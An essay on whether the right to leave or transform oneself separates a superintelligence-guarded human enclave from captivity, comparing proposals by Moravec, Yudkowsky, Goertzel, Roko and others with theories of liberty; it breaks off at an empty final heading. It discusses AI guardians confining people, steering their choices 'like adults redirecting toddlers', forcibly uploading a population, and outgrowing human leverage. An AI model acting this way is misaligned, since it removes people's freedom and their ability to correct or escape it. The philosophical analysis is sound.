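# Exit and self-transformation rights as the line between a protected human enclave and captivity

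## What is a protected human enclave, and what would it mean to leave one?

A protected human enclave is a territory that a far more powerful AI, or a civilization of AIs, sets aside for humans and guarantees to them. Inside it, people go on living much as they do now. No such place exists; the idea comes from writers who ask what could happen to ordinary humans once machines greatly surpass them. *Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, proposes perhaps the plainest version, which is to wall off the Earth or the whole Solar System, keep it for humans forever, and decide separately what to do with the rest of the universe. The essay treats setting aside one star system out of something like a septillion as a trivial sacrifice, and expects people to reason better about the far future once their own survival no longer depends on the answer.

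The essay does not say on what terms inhabitants could leave the enclave. This is a large omission because a wall that keeps danger out could also keep the inhabitants in, and someone who looked only at their health and comfort might be unable to tell a refuge from a prison. Leaving can also mean several different acts, and an enclave could allow some and forbid others.

### The guardian and its guarantee

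The powerful AI in these accounts is a superintelligence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define this as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outperform this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues also warn that such a system would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could upload a human brain.

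The guardian is the AI, or group of AIs, that guarantees the enclave and could close it. The outside civilization is the society of AIs, uploads and enhanced people beyond the border. Any account of why a guardian would protect the enclave is speculative. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another online essay, suggests that AIs with even a slight regard for human welfare might use a tiny share of the available resources to keep humanity going. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, adds that a superintelligence might guard older species because it values diversity, or because it would rather protect a being that may be sentient than risk wronging it. Van Belle concedes that no evidence supports these conjectures, and gives equal confidence to the principle that a superintelligence would put its own needs above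 human ones.

The inhabitants could not force the guardian to keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, liken such a conflict to a human playing chess against a modern program. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simple game. An AI stronger than any human government takes something that humans own, and they lose its value, H. If they try to punish the AI, they lose H plus what they spend on the attempt, C, while the AI evades or undoes the punishment and loses nothing. Since H + C is always a bigger loss than H, humans are better off not punishing the AI, so the threat of punishment does not deter it.

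Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when humans could bargain with an AI that cares nothing for them and stay at least as well off as they were before AI. They would need leverage, which could come from the AI's dependence on what they supply or from the damage they could do if bargaining failed. Suppose the AI no longer depends on them. Let x be the share of all resources that would leave humans exactly as well off as before, and γ (gamma) the fraction of the AI's output that humans could destroy in a conflict. Then only if x is smaller than γ is there a bargain that leaves humans better off than before and that the AI prefers to conflict.

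Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how many times more productive AI has made those resources. Humans keep their old level of welfare, 1 − e^(−1), when x = 1/s. If AI has made resources a hundred times more productive, humans need only a hundredth of everything, but to secure it they must be able to threaten more than a hundredth of the AI's output. Better technology helps humans by lowering x, but it also lowers γ, the fraction of output they can threaten, because a fixed amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that capable AI will outgrow human leverage, and allows that AI might continue to depend on humans if new work for them kept appearing. The outside civilization seems unlikely to depend on an enclave that lives apart from it, since the enclave would supply little that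 anyone outside needs. Without leverage, the inhabitants keep what they have only if the guardian gives enough weight to their welfare.

Keeping AI out of the enclave would not remove the imbalance. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* ("fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly, and AGI is AI of roughly human level) proposes that everyone now alive should be able to choose to live in a galaxy without AGI. But something has to enforce the ban, and the essay acknowledges that the enforcer would probably have to remain more capable than the galaxy's human inhabitants forever.

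A smaller case is easier to reason about, so imagine an enclave of one million people on Earth. They have plenty of food, energy and medical care, and they elect a council that makes their domestic law. A guardian controls the border in both directions but takes no part in the council's politics. The inhabitants cannot overpower it or slip past it. They could be happy there, or the enclave could resemble the "zookeeper" future, in which an omnipotent AI keeps some humans who lament their fate. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes this future as one of twelve by the physicist Max Tegmark.

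### Four ways out

To exit the enclave is to stop being one of its inhabitants. The simplest way is to move elsewhere with one's body and mind unchanged. A person who does this needs a destination where a human body can survive, and the guardian has to let them leave.

Enhancing oneself means changing one's body or mind beyond the ordinary human range while remaining a living organism, such as by gaining a lifespan of many centuries or a memory several times larger than anyone has now. Whether this counts as leaving the enclave depends on whom the enclave is for. If it is for ordinary humans only, a man who enlarges his memory enough loses his place in it, even if he never moves away. The roboticist Moravec (1993) drew the line this way in *The Age of Robots*, permitting improvement within broad human bounds on Earth and anything further only to those who give up living there.

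Uploading is copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Uploading and enhancement together make up self-transformation. Uploading doesn't require leaving the enclave either, since the computer could be inside it. If the process copies the mind without destroying the brain, one version of the person could leave while the other stays.

Joining the outside civilization as a member means gaining the same standing as its other members, including whatever rights they have to own things, make agreements and take part in decisions. The existing members have to agree to this. Uploading isn't enough to make someone a member, as a thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) shows. Emma already has the form of an upload, since she is an emulation of a whole human brain, with the beliefs and background knowledge of an ordinary person. But she isn't a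 member of any society, and an imaginary company called OpenMind confines her to its research center and to virtual environments there.

Each of the four exits can be open or closed, which gives sixteen combinations, and existing proposals differ considerably in which exits they leave open. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, people choose whether to enter the galaxy, but the essay describes no way back, and they probably could not observe what happens elsewhere. Moving away and joining are therefore closed. Self-transformation might be open, since the essay leaves undecided whether the ban should cover uploads and favors letting humans become vastly more intelligent, provided they do it slowly and with great care. Clark (2025), in issue 427 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, summarizes with approval a scenario with nearly the opposite arrangement. People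 there may merge with machines and leave the planet, upload themselves, or stay on Earth unaugmented, but the scenario does not include the option of leaving Earth unaugmented.

In the enclave of one million, the guardian decides who crosses the border, while the council decides whether a clinic may enhance its patients or a laboratory may scan their brains. The guardian could open the border to everybody while the council outlawed every form of self-transformation, or close it while the council permitted them all.

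### The exit condition

The exit condition is the claim that an enclave protects its inhabitants, and does not merely hold them, only if they have a right of exit. In its full form it runs as follows:

An enclave protects its inhabitants only if every competent adult has a right to take any of the four exits that is physically possible. This right must hold against both the guardian and the enclave's own government.

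A weaker form requires only that at least one exit be open. A guardian that lets people out only as uploads passes this weaker test but fails the stronger one, and an inhabitant who believes that uploading would kill her has no exit she could use. The words "physically possible" are included because Genewein and colleagues raise a doubt about uploading. A guardian that cannot upload anyone is not withholding an exit by failing to offer uploading.

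A "right" here is primarily a right against being stopped, which philosophers call a negative right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains negative rights as those that require others to abstain from interference. A right to be helped to leave would require much more of the guardian, such as providing transport, surgery, honest information or a habitable place to go. If the guardian of the one million stopped policing the border, but the land beyond was covered in machinery and had no breathable air, the guardian would have respected the negative right even though nobody could leave. The inhabitants would have formal exit, meaning that nobody forbids or physically prevents leaving, but they would lack effective exit, which requires the knowledge, means and destination to leave with bearable hardship. The exit condition as worded requires only the negative right, so anyone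 who thinks the inhabitants are also owed help needs a further argument.

The phrase "only if" makes exit necessary for protection, but not sufficient. If a guardian left every gate open but let a curable plague kill half the inhabitants before they could leave, nobody would call that protection, though the inhabitants would hardly be captives either. So a person could hold that free exit is enough to rule out captivity but not enough for protection, and an argument for one of these claims does not establish the other.

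No school of thought defends the exit condition as a whole, and its parts come from people who were mostly writing about something else. The case of Emma best supports the claim that exit is necessary. She says at first that she would prefer to leave, and security measures defeat her attempts. Later she rarely tries, but the measures stay in place day and night. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that her confinement curtails her freedom even when she is not trying to escape, and that it wrongs her as it would wrong an innocent prisoner. If that is right, the contentment of the million inhabitants would not excuse a locked border. But the cases differ, since Emma had asked to go and her keeper is the company developing her, whereas a guardian might sincerely believe it was shielding people from something worse outside.

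*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a right for digital people to leave certain conditions permanently, because anyone with a saved copy could otherwise bring them back. That right would cover an inhabitant after she uploads, but it leaves open whether she had a right to upload. Support for a right to self-transformation is more scattered. Clark hopes for a future with many choices about what to become. One commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* wants individuals to have a say over their share of the universe and "especially their own mind". Another replies that a million careless people with access to their own brains would give themselves new mental illnesses.

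The idea that exit might not be sufficient comes from an old conception of freedom, in which a free person is not subject to another's arbitrary power. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), which treats the loss of human autonomy as an existential risk, draws on this conception. By that standard, an open border does not make the million inhabitants free, because the guardian that opened it could close it again.

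## What have designers of such enclaves proposed about leaving?

Moravec set out detailed terms for leaving as early as 1993. *The Age of Robots* describes an Earth around 2050 where robot companies do nearly all the work and humans live on the taxes these companies pay. Moravec calls this the long, comfortable retirement of the "original-model human race". The companies are far more intelligent than their customers, but they obey laws that humans built into their software, and only humans vote. Moravec's guardian therefore answers to human voters, unlike the guardian of the one million.

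### Transformation at the price of residence

Someone who replaced one part of their body and brain after another with better artificial parts could become as powerful as a robot company, but without the laws built into such companies. Moravec thought that outlawing these transformations would drive some people to attempt them in secret, leading to ugly confrontations when the authorities found out. Without any restrictions, however, transformed humans might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. As a compromise, he drew the line at broad human bounds and required anyone who wants to cross it to use what he calls a "radical escape clause".

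A woman who uses the clause gives up her legal standing as a human being. She loses police protection, her subsidized income, her vote and her right to live on Earth. In exchange, she gets a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there, without help or interference from Earth.

The payment goes beyond the negative right in the exit condition, since it gives her means and a destination. But she gives up a lifetime income, which may have lasted centuries, for a single sum. Moravec offers no way to regain legal standing. He also suggests that the companies' duty to suppress outlaws might grow into a defense of the planet against threats from space, which could block a transformed person from returning home. He calls the departure a banishment, and expects that people who leave late may be absorbed by beings already established in space.

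The clause restricts transformation but not travel, since Moravec expects companies to sell ordinary humans luxury trips anywhere in the solar system. His account gives less assurance that people would be well informed when they decided whether to leave. He expects the companies to study human psychology in detail and steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". Because the companies depend on their customers' spending, they would have a commercial reason to discourage anyone from leaving for good.

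Moravec adds that voters might let one copy of a person stay on Earth while a bolder copy emigrates. The copy that stays would first be psychologically modified to prefer staying. This would settle the conflict by removing that copy's wish to leave rather than respecting it.

*A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, the essay that Clark summarized in September 2025, describes a similar settlement for a different reason. Moravec feared what transformed humans might do to the planet. In the essay, even kind transformed humans, the "Enhanced", would spoil ordinary life, because they would understand so much more than their neighbors that they would end up treating those neighbors as wards or zoo animals. The Enhanced themselves would feel like adults confined to a childhood playroom. Early in the 22nd century, a network of superintelligences called the Aegis foresees these problems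 and proposes the "Exodus Accord", under which Earth becomes a preserve for unaugmented "Baselines" and the Enhanced go into space. The Aegis then splits in two. One part stays to run the preserve and enforce the Accord, and the other travels with the Enhanced.

The Accord sets three limits on anyone who remains:

- Treatments may restore a lost ability but not raise an ordinary one. Doctors may treat Parkinson's disease, but they may not speed up working memory.
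- Thinking must stay inside the skull, without a permanent connection to a computer network.
- Public life runs at human speed, so nobody may think or act faster than the pace of a conversation.

The Accord's limits are tighter than Moravec's. He would let a person of average intelligence become as clever as the cleverest human alive, since that is still within human bounds. The Accord would forbid this because the treatment doesn't repair anything.

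Anyone who wants to merge minds or live in a computer network needs only "a ticket on a ship". The essay presents this as a division by choice, which it is for a person who wants both a faster mind and a life in space. But a schoolteacher who wants a faster memory and also wants to keep teaching in her home town has to pick one. Moravec's clause and the Accord both tie self-transformation to moving away, so nobody can choose one without the other. The Accord also lacks Moravec's severance payment. Food, housing and medical care are free in the essay's future, but money still buys scarce things. The essay leaves open whether a berth on the ship is one of them and whether a passenger could ever come back.

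### A guardian that comes along

Moravec's leavers leave Earth's guardian behind entirely. The Enhanced take part of theirs with them, and an older proposal would have made this unavoidable for nearly everyone. In 2001, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, argued about Yudkowsky's idea of a "Sysop" (system operator), a superintelligence that runs through all the matter in the Solar System and enforces every citizen's rights. Strictly speaking, the Sysop does not guard an enclave, because its rule has no border. People would own the matter they used for computing but would control it by sending requests to the Sysop. A request that violated somebody's rights would fail, much as a computer refuses a forbidden command.

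In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that this put someone else in charge of his property. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage. He granted that either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inward.

Another subscriber, Justin Corwin, described an experiment that would simulate minds of roughly human intelligence, hurt most of them, and kill them at the end by reusing their matter. If the Sysop forbade this, he asked, why not just leave its space? Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that the starship would have to be made of matter from the Solar System, where the Sysop is already present in everything. When the traveler reached Centauri, they would build with tools that spread the Sysop further. Probably only unmodified living tissue could do without the Sysop. Yudkowsky thought people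 need not notice any of this until someone tried to torture another person.

Corwin could travel, enhance himself or upload, and the Sysop would stop him only if he violated someone's rights. The Sysop could meet even the full exit condition, although a citizen could never settle anywhere beyond its rule. Whether this is captivity depends on whether one objects to being confined to a place or to living under a ruler one cannot escape. Corwin's own example supports having such a ruler, because the simulated minds could not run away, and a person able to escape the Sysop could take victims along.

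In Yudkowsky's account, the Sysop is a friendly superintelligence that runs the world because it has concluded that this is best. Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop ever went wrong. He also asked whether a citizen could split off a private universe and leave the Sysop permanently, and whether two friends could do this together, or all the citizens by unanimous decision. Yudkowsky (2001), in a second *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, didn't answer the questions about splitting off but did address the fear of a breakdown. If a catastrophe made the arrangement unworkable, the Sysop would drop it, and anyone who wished could leave in a "lifeboat" free of the Sysop. He conceded that torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, but by assumption the alternative was total extinction.

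The lifeboat is available only once the guardian agrees that its rule has failed. But Fehlinger worried about a guardian whose judgment had decayed, and such a guardian might never agree. A citizen who saw the decay before the Sysop did would have to stay.

That December, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, told the list to consider the scenario "junked". He dropped it because a substantial minority of people kept picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief who hands out favors, not because he had decided it was wrong. He took their reaction to be an instinct and had given up arguing with it. He pointed out that nobody expects a law of physics to interfere with a falling rock, and thought people would eventually learn that some minds meddle no more than physics does. The comparison fits poorly with his account of the lifeboat, because the Sysop would abandon its entire arrangement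 if its judgment changed, and gravity has no judgment. He added that people under a Sysop could still transform their own minds without its help, though he advised against it because they would have fewer safe or workable routes to choose from.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) gives an explicit rule for the guardian's judgment. The AI he favors would follow a principle of "Voluntary Joyous Growth", maximizing happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Because these goals can conflict, the AI would weigh them against each other by maximizing something like aH + bG + cC, where H, G and C stand for happiness, growth and choice, and a, b and c are their weights.

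Under Goertzel's proposal, the AI would respect a person's decision to remain human or to stop being human, but he says that free choice for everyone is "not an absolute commandment". When two beings want incompatible things, the AI would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall.

Suppose the AI could close the enclave of one million and use its matter for something else, which would lower C by 10 units but raise H and G by 30 each. With equal weights, the AI would close the enclave. If a and b were equal, it would keep the enclave open only if c were more than six times as large as either. These invented numbers illustrate how the rule favors leaving over staying. An inhabitant who leaves to become something greater adds to growth as well as exercising choice, so the AI would seldom have a reason to stop her, while staying unchanged counts only as an exercise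 of choice.

Goertzel describes Damien Broderick's novel *Transcension*, in which a superhuman AI rules an Earth divided into several regions. The AI eventually decides that maintaining human lives no longer fits its other goals, and uploads the whole population so that it can look after them more easily. Because the AI forces everyone to leave, a right to leave would not help those who wanted to stay.

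Goertzel considered a stricter rule that put choice first and used happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. He liked it less because people could then refuse happiness and growth forever in private video-game worlds. "Human Preservationism", at the other extreme, would forbid people to stop being human even if everyone wanted to. Goertzel found this position consistent but knew of no serious transhumanist (an advocate of transforming human beings through technology) who held it. He did take seriously the idea of an AI dictator that would guarantee peace and prosperity and prevent humans from creating dangerous technologies. Such a dictator might well prevent self-transformation in practice, even without a doctrine that people must remain human.

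In Tegmark's dictator scenario, as Conn summarizes it, everybody knows that a benevolent AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. In the zookeeper scenario, humans feel like zoo animals. These descriptions distinguish the two futures by how the inhabitants feel, and neither mentions whether anyone may leave.

In Tegmark's "gatekeeper" scenario, an AI exists to prevent any other superintelligence. Some people have merged with machines, but technological progress has stopped forever, so they can enhance themselves only up to a fixed limit. In his "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together in peace because all respect property rights. Tegmark's schoolteacher could keep her job and her house there after enhancing herself, which Moravec and the Accord would not allow. The Protopian essay's argument implies that this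 peace probably could not last without turning the ordinary humans into wards.

### Separate worlds and sealed borders

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) gives each person a separate utopia to avoid trouble between neighbors. An AI called an Advocate works out what its client would want after reflection and builds a world to match. People can pool their resources to share a utopia. Baseline rules apply everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon.

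People have little reason to leave a world designed around their own wishes, but those created to populate it may have more. Roko expects most humans to want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top, and accepts that being stuck lower down harms even those who consent to it. His example is a man who keeps a harem of companions created for him in a volcano lair. Roko argues that banning such companions would not clearly help them, since it would deny them lives they would have enjoyed.

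In the longer discussion under *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko would extend to ELYSIUM a safeguard from Scott Alexander's Archipelago, an imagined world of many self-governing communities. Its central government sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and explain where to submit a request to leave. In ELYSIUM, this would give a created person an honest education and a chance to opt out. This is the only design in this section that makes an outsider responsible for telling inhabitants that they may leave.

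Thomas Cederborg, the proposal's main critic in the discussion, had already described someone this would not help. Bob wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Bob's Advocate may not torture anyone and may create only minds that agree to exist, so it creates OldSteve, a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to exist. OldSteve gladly consents, then suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Nobody tortures him or keeps information from him, and he might well decline to leave even if a teacher came and explained how.

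Cederborg also points out that Alexander's safeguard concerns human children under a human government, whereas Bob's Advocate is a clever AI trying to hurt someone. That difference seems decisive, because an opt-out works only for people whose wishes the guardian did not design. OldSteve is no more able to use one than Moravec's copy, which was designed to prefer staying.

A second part of Roko's plan conflicts with the first. To stop one world from harming another, he suggests a "cosmic block", which would let people hide their utopias from others except for a few agreed tests, such as whether torture is going on. This would make emigration harder, because nobody can apply to join a hidden world. He later suggests that a block could remove a person from someone else's memory. Cederborg replies that this would also remove every conversation about that person, and so damage memories of many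 other relationships.

*Stratified Utopia*, another online essay, would withhold information on a much larger scale. It arranges the future in ten levels, with familiar lives near Earth and stranger ones in distant galaxies. Level 0 is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. People live for centuries at Level 2 and in computer simulations at Level 6. Level 9 may have no conscious beings, only matter arranged to satisfy some ideal. The author estimates the chance of this arrangement at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of four premises (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.30).

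"Firewalls" keep people in the inner levels from learning about the outer ones. The author argues that without them, ordinary concerns might seem trivial beside cosmic projects, and outsiders might change people's values with offers and arguments. But the author concedes that it is unjust for people near the center to live worse lives, by most standards of welfare, than those farther out without knowing it. As a remedy, people who die in the inner levels could move to a higher level if they would endorse this on reflection. Alternatively, the system could copy people while they are alive and move one of the copies.

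The dead person in this scheme never asked to leave, because she did not know there was anywhere to go. Somebody else works out what she would have wanted. This hypothetical permission does not help her while she is alive and might want a longer life. When a reader asked whether living forever would require leaving Earth, the author thought it plausible, unless ordinary people turned out not to mind immortal neighbors.

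In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, LessWrong user kh proposes the most completely sealed enclave. The note probably dates from 2025 or later, since it uses the 2025 world population to calculate each person's share of the universe. People who choose the AGI-free galaxy would wake up on a planet with institutions as close as possible to today's. Under kh's proposal, AIs must not manipulate people before they choose, and should undo any earlier manipulation as far as they can. Ideally, they would consult the version of the person who lived before AGI.

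The protection ends once the person is inside. Nobody would intervene if the inhabitants were about to kill themselves with an engineered plague, became fascists, or ran a vast torturing operation. The proposal describes no way for an inhabitant being tortured to leave, and she would have nobody outside to call on. Her ancestors may have chosen the galaxy carefully, but she was born there and had no such choice, because the offer is for people alive now.

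In one version of the seal, kh suggests that the galaxy could be so far away that the expansion of the universe hides all outside activity from it. The settlers might sleep frozen for a long time before reaching it. From there, the inhabitants presumably could not travel back to the outside civilization. The exit condition covers only exits that are physically possible, so the enclave would meet its requirements on moving away and joining the outside civilization because both had become impossible. This seems wrong, since the founders would have chosen the distance. The condition should also cover exits that founders or guardians deliberately put out of reach.

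kh lists variations that would loosen the seal. The ban on AGI could last 100 or 1,000 years instead of forever, a person could split into two copies with only one entering the galaxy, or there could be many galaxies with different rules. AIs might also revive people after death in some other place that has no contact with the galaxy, which resembles the remedy in *Stratified Utopia*. One reader worried that humanity would fracture into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate, and wanted an arrangement somewhere between isolation and forced participation.

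The note is only partly a blueprint, since kh gives less than a 1% chance to a future in which each person receives a fair share of the universe. The proposal is mainly a test for people who would trust an AI to improve itself without limit. They should ask whether the AI would keep even this one promise for trillions of years.

### The terms compared

None of these designs promises a right of re-entry to people who have left or been transformed. In the table, "not specified" means that the design leaves the term open rather than ruling it out.

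| Design | Who may leave | In what form | At what price | With what information | Chance of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Robots* | Anyone on Earth | Transformed beyond human bounds; ordinary humans may take trips | Legal standing, income, vote and residence, against a severance payment | Companies may steer people's decisions | No procedure; planetary defenses possible |
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Any citizen, but not beyond the Sysop's rule except in the "lifeboat" | Any | None stated | Not specified | Not specified |
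| Goertzel's Voluntary Joyous Growth | Anyone, unless happiness and growth outweigh the choice | Human or transformed | None stated | Not specified | Not specified |
| Tegmark's dictator and zookeeper, as Conn summarizes them | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The dictator's subjects know that an AI rules | Not specified |
| Roko's ELYSIUM | Created inhabitants, through an opt-out | Not specified | None stated | Lessons about other worlds, though some worlds may hide | Not specified |
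| *A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence* | Anyone who wants enhancement beyond the Accord's limits | Enhanced or uploaded | Life on Earth and a ticket | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Stratified Utopia* | The dead, if they would endorse it; possibly copies of the living | Physical or uploaded | None stated | Firewalls hide the outer levels | Not specified |
| *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* | Nobody, once inside, in the main version | None described | Does not arise | No news from outside | None described for those who enter |

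## Does an open door separate protection from captivity?

Tegmark's dictator and zookeeper scenarios differ in how the inhabitants feel about their lives, but people's feelings may be no evidence of whether they can leave. The classic 17th-century example is in *Of Power*, a chapter of John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with somebody he has longed to see. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and prefers to stay. Locke expects everyone to agree that the man stays voluntarily, yet he "has not freedom to be gone".

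For Locke, a person is free with respect to an action if he could do it or refrain from it, whichever he preferred. The man in the locked room stays voluntarily, because he prefers to stay, but he is not free, because he could not leave if he changed his mind. Locke takes the same view of a paralyzed man who prefers to sit still.

Suppose the guardian of the one million closes the border and every inhabitant is glad to be there. They all stay voluntarily, though none is free to leave. Neither a survey of their happiness nor a count of departures would reveal that the border is closed. Locke argues later in the chapter that uneasiness moves people to act, so a contented man stays as he is even after someone convinces him that he could do better. Contented inhabitants would therefore not try to leave, whether or not the border was closed. To find out whether it was, one would have to know what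 happens to an inhabitant who tries to leave.

A defender of the locked border could accept all of this and ask what the man in the room has lost, since he does not want to leave.

### Open doors and altered wishes

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in one's way, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains negative liberty as a matter of how many doors are open to a person.

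Berlin at first came close to defining negative liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do. He rejected this definition in the 1969 introduction to his *Four Essays on Liberty* because it implied that people could become freer by losing their desires, even if a tyrant had conditioned them to stop wanting what he withheld. Berlin found this absurd, so he counted open doors toward a person's freedom even if the person has no wish to go through them.

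Contentment doesn't make a lock harmless. If it did, a captor could make any lock harmless by making the captives content, and a superintelligent guardian would probably be much better at this than any human tyrant. For the same reason, Moravec's plan to modify one copy of a person so that it prefers to stay on Earth would not set that copy free.

In a footnote to "Two Concepts of Liberty", Berlin wrote that a person's freedom depends on more than the number of possibilities open to her. It also depends on how easy each one is to use, how important it is in her plan of life, how far deliberate human acts have opened or closed it, and what value her society puts on it. In an enclave with four exits, a single open one may therefore be worth a great deal to one inhabitant and almost nothing to another.

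The footnote also brings back part of the problem. If a door's importance depends on a person's plan of life, a guardian that shapes people's plans can make a locked door less important. Berlin's appeal to the values of the surrounding society helps when a tyrant has conditioned only a few people, but it helps much less in an enclave, where the guardian might have influenced everyone.

Berlin's lecture also describes a man who escapes an enemy by going indoors and locking every entrance. He may be freer than if the enemy had captured him, but he is not freer than if he had won. People who accept an enclave because they cannot compete with the outside civilization are in a similar position, except that Berlin's man locked the door himself and can presumably open it again.

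### The doorkeeper

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that Berlin's account of freedom requires too little. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), he considers a person choosing between doors A and B who wants to go through A. According to Thomas Hobbes, she is free if A is open. Berlin requires B to be open too, since otherwise someone who wanted to go through a locked door could free herself by learning to prefer the open one.

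Pettit then adds a doorkeeper who intends to lock B. The woman flatters him until he changes his mind. Both doors are now open, so by Berlin's standard she has freed herself through flattery. Pettit finds this as absurd as becoming free by changing what one wants. He concludes that she is free only if both doors are open and no doorkeeper has the power to close them at will. He uses the term "domination" for being subject to such a power, whether or not anyone uses it.

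Prospect's *Book review Just Freedom by Philip Pettit* describes Pettit's example of Nora, from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing. Pettit thinks she is still unfree because she is subject to that power.

If the guardian of the one million has kept the border open for 500 years and has never turned anyone back, the inhabitants are free to leave on Berlin's account, but on Pettit's they are in Nora's position. The council might word its letters carefully and a journalist might decide not to write an article criticizing the guardian, even though the guardian has never threatened anybody.

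Pettit's two cases are not quite alike, however, because the prisoner who learns to love his cell is still locked in, while the woman who flatters the doorkeeper gets the door opened. So one could say she has gained the freedom to leave, but in a degrading way that leaves her dependent on the doorkeeper's mood.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of the negative view, think it can explain much of what troubles Pettit. They judge a person's freedom by which actions she could perform in combination. Suppose the guardian would close the border to anyone who had criticized it. An inhabitant could criticize the guardian on Monday or leave on Tuesday, but not both, so she is less free even if she never criticizes anyone and nobody ever stops her. If the guardian would let her go whatever she had said or done, she has lost no freedom on this account. Her freedom therefore depends on how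 the guardian would act in many possible situations, whereas Pettit objects to the guardian having the power to stop her at all.

This difference is decisive for an enclave, because no human arrangement could bind a guardian of this kind. Pettit's usual remedies for domination are laws, courts and citizens able to resist their government. These work because officials depend on other people's cooperation. The inhabitants could write a constitution that guarantees an open border, but they could not enforce it against a superintelligence, for the reasons Thompson and Mohseni give. They might still gather evidence about the guardian's behavior.

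The guardian could perhaps bind itself by dividing control of the border among several AIs and letting any one of them veto a closure. This would protect the inhabitants if one AI changed its mind, but they would still depend on the AIs not all agreeing to close the border. Leaving might not help either, since anyone who moves to the outside civilization could depend just as much on whoever is most powerful there.

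If protection required freedom from domination, probably no enclave under a superintelligence could protect anyone. A guardian that had kept the gate open for five centuries would fail the test, as would one that had sealed it on the first day. This is a good reason to distinguish domination from captivity. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald dominates Nora, but she is not a captive in the way she would be if he locked her in the house, and she walks out at the end of the play.

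### What makes someone a captive

The most careful definitions of captivity come from philosophers who write about animals. Gruen (2011), in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity*, defines it as a condition in which a normally functioning adult is "confined and controlled and is reliant on those in control" for her basic needs. Delon, in *Animal Capabilities and Freedom in the City*, holds that someone is a captive if and only if confinement, control and reliance are all present.

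Gruen's definition does not mention suffering, and she allows that a captive may be safe, well fed and free of pain. She also allows that captives may change their desires to suit their confinement. She still thinks they lose something, because the process of satisfying one's own interests is valuable in itself, and someone who receives everything from a keeper does not go through it.

By this definition, protection and captivity can go together. In *Captive Wildlife Sanctuaries*, Doyle describes places that give elephants, tigers and chimpanzees a lifelong home after years in circuses or laboratories. The animals have more space and choice than before, and their keepers protect them, but Doyle still calls them captive. Releasing them might be cruel. Gruen points out that wild animals bred in captivity would die if set free. In *Captive for Life*, a chapter about species that survive only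 in breeding programs, Braverman (2014) asks whether captivity might be a fate worse than death. Someone who answers no must still accept that people have saved these species by keeping them captive.

A guardian could lock the enclave's border and still shield the inhabitants from every danger outside, so the exit condition is wrong if it means that a locked enclave gives no protection. It is more plausible as a claim about when inhabitants are captives, whatever else the guardian does for them.

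Gruen limits her definition to normally functioning adults because young children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities have to rely on others anyway. A guardian might try to extend this exception to all humans, since even the cleverest adult could look like a toddler next to a superintelligence. Moravec's robot companies steer their customers as if they were toddlers. *When Autonomy Breaks* describes a scenario in which a well-meaning AI places the human race under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them in their own interest.

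But Gruen's exception depends on whether people can look after themselves, and they don't lose that ability because somebody cleverer exists. A chess champion has no right to run weaker players' lives. The exception might apply if people had lost the ability to make decisions after generations of leaving them to AI. Even then, it would be odd for a guardian to benefit from a loss it had caused. Delon would reject the exception, since he accepts that children can be captives too.

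### Emma's contentment

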